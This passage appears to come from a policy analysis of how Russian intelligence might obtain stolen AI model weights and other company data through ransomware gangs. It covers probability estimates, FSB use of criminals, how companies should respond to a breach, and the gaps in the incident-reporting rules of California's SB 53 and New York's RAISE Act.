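If all five numbers for weights were at the top of their ranges, the result would be about 16% a year, and if all were at the bottom, it would be less than one in 100,000. The guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but this range is too wide for the 0.5% estimate to be used to set an insurance premium. The comparison between weights and lesser data is more reliable because both calculations use the same guesses for three of the steps. A mistake in one of those guesses changes both results by the same factor, so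 lesser data remains about ten times as likely as weights to reach the state.

If the state set the task, the third and fourth steps become nearly certain, and the figure for weights rises to about 2.5%. That figure applies only to years when officers give such an order, which may be rare. If we also assume they do so in one year out of ten, the overall figure would be about 0.7%.

The 2.5% estimate may be too low or too high. An officer who wants weights can tell the gang what they are and where to look, which makes the second step more likely. But 0.5 was the chance that any criminals anywhere would get into any leading developer, and a single gang acting on an order would probably have a lower chance.

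The estimate leaves out purchased access, in which a criminal steals only a login and the state's own hackers take the files. The total chance that Russia obtains an AI company's data is therefore higher than these figures, perhaps much higher.

### Does Russia need criminals for this?

Russian intelligence has capable hackers of its own. In July 2026 the EU and Britain blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for a decade of espionage and attempted sabotage. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that French authorities held one of the centre's units responsible for attempts to break into defence ministry email accounts and for a 2025 theft from a research institute that works closely with the French defence industry. Britain said that Centre 16 had also tried to shut down part of Poland's electricity grid, which could have left about 500,000 people without power in winter.

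The state also recruits new hackers. *EU and UK sanction Russia's entire cyber ecosystem* (Stan, 2026) mentions a front company that looked for them at universities.

An organisation with these abilities could attack an AI company without criminals' help, but the services have used criminals despite having good hackers of their own. Secret Blizzard, also known as Turla, used a criminal botnet, and it is one of the groups that Western officials attribute to Centre 16. Ben Read of Google told The Record that capabilities from criminals can be "cheaper and more deniable" than those a state develops itself.

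Saving resources is a stronger reason than deniability for Russian intelligence to get files from criminals. Deniability is less useful when the EU is prepared to punish criminals for supporting Russia's aims, whether or not anyone ordered them to. But an officer who gets files from a gang still doesn't have to use up an exploit or occupy his own team for months.

The objection is a good one for the most valuable targets, though. If the Kremlin badly wanted a particular unreleased model, it would be strange to leave stealing it to a ransomware affiliate who might sell the weights to someone else. Criminals are more likely to supply things the services would not have sought themselves but would be glad to have.

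### Would a gang bother?

Gangs want money quickly, and intelligence work pays slowly if at all. A criminal inside an AI company would probably take whatever he could use for extortion that week and might not spend nine days copying a large model slowly enough to avoid notice. This is a strong reason to keep the second number low for weights.

Impatience for money is a weak reason to expect a gang to keep stolen files from the state, since the gang can demand a ransom and still give an intelligence officer a copy. Impatience could even help the state, because a gang that wants to be paid quickly is unlikely to check who is behind a buyer's username.

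### What the known cases leave out

Nobody knows how well the known cases represent the rest. Prosecutors and journalists have good reason to publicise a gang that works with the FSB, while thousands of ordinary ransomware attacks get little attention. Recorded Future concentrated on targets of Operation Endgame, which were important enough for several police forces to pursue together. Such cases make state involvement look more common than it is. HSToday's *Russia’s FSB Protected Evil Corp Gang That Carried Out Nato Cyber-Attacks* quotes Britain's National Crime Agency as saying that Evil Corp held a "privileged position", which implies that most gangs do not.

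Other gaps in the record make state involvement look rarer than it is. Officers don't announce what they receive, and companies keep some break-ins quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. The Academi break-in might never have become known without the war in Ukraine and the Conti leak that followed. The record of official action against hackers may be incomplete too, since Recorded Future believes that Russia has made arrests it never publicised.

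Publicity probably makes it seem that officers give tasks more often than they do, and secrecy probably hides how often they receive files they never asked for. Correcting for both would lower the estimated likelihood of tasking and raise the third number somewhat, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### What a breached AI company should assume

Paying a ransom can't get back data that has already been copied. British police found no record that LockBit had deleted any victim's data since 2022. A payment may also break sanctions law if the gang turns out to be Evil Corp. Recorded Future says Western governments are moving towards bans on ransom payments, so more payments may become illegal. A company might still pay to get its computers working again, but it can't rely on the payment to protect it against espionage.

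A company should also be careful with the word "criminal". Even if investigators correctly conclude that the intruder belonged to a ransomware gang or was a teenager acting alone, the company may not know who has the files now or who will have them next year. OpenAI relied too heavily on such a conclusion after the 2023 theft from its internal forum.

How a company responds should depend on what it lost. Stolen logins become useless once the company replaces them and cancels the open sessions, so that comes first and is worth doing within hours. Stolen conversations can't be changed, so the company can only warn the people who wrote them, starting with officials, journalists and others whom a foreign service might want to blackmail or recruit. The company can do little about stolen weights or methods except find out exactly what left the network. This requires records of outgoing traffic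 that go back a long way, because intruders can keep their access for months, as the Yahoo hackers did.

Suppliers' security matters as much as the developer's own. Mercor, for example, held information about several leading developers. A developer can protect its weights very well while a contractor stores the instructions for its next round of training. Developers should know what each supplier holds and require suppliers to report break-ins quickly, even if the thieves seem interested only in money.

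Companies also have a legal reason to watch their suppliers. In New York, they can face substantial liability for a data breach that began at a vendor, according to Warshaw Burstein's *Data Breach Liability in New York* (2026).

### Would the company have to report the theft?

California and New York have passed laws that require developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but in most cases neither law would require them to report the kind of theft discussed here. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

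The obstacle is the definition of a critical safety incident. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a theft of model weights counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The amended New York text, published by the New York State Senate, uses the same words. If a gang copied a company's best model and gave it to the FSB, and nobody was hurt, the theft would not meet this part of either definition. That part also doesn't mention stolen training methods, source code or customer conversations.

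Another part of the definition covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which includes property damage of more than a billion dollars. The damage has to come from an incident in which the model itself does something dangerous, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A theft by human hackers would not qualify, even though the stolen model may well be worth that much. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count either, according to the California State Assembly's summary of the bill.

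A theft could become reportable later, if someone used the stolen weights and people were injured. The developer would then have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. But it would first have to learn that its stolen model had caused the injuries, which would be difficult if the model was running on a server inside a Russian ministry. By then a warning would also be much less useful than on the day of the theft.

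Legislators in both states had considered wider rules. An earlier version of the New York bill, also published by the New York State Senate, would have required companies to report any theft of weights, or unauthorised access to them, within 72 hours if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Companies could have disputed whether a particular theft met that test, but the duty to report would not have depended on anyone being injured. In California, amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the state legislature.

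One argument for narrow definitions is that officials would get more notices than they had time to read if developers had to report every infected laptop. That argument doesn't work well for thefts of model weights, which should be rare and would each deserve attention.

Both laws require the largest developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. Neither law requires developers to promise in their frameworks that they will tell the government about any theft of weights, but a developer that made this promise and broke it could be fined.

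Other laws still apply. Crespo and Porter explain that New York's general breach law requires a company that loses residents' personal information to notify them within 30 days, and that the protected categories now include medical and health insurance data. The law could cover some stolen chatbot conversations and would cover many of the identity records that Mercor may have lost. But notifying the affected people doesn't ensure that anyone who tracks Russian intelligence hears about the theft.

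The incident rules in SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave a larger gap for suppliers. The rules apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so they do not cover a company that only supplies training data, even if it holds the secrets of five such developers.

New York could close part of the gap without a new law, because the office that enforces the RAISE Act can add reporting requirements. California's law provides for an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers it covers, but not of its definition of a critical safety incident.

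Until the rules change, a developer whose weights are stolen can report the theft voluntarily. Both laws exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, but a theft that falls outside the definition may not get that protection, so the developer may hesitate. The FBI is probably a better place to start, because it has investigated several of the gangs in these cases and is more likely than a state office to know whom the thieves talk to.
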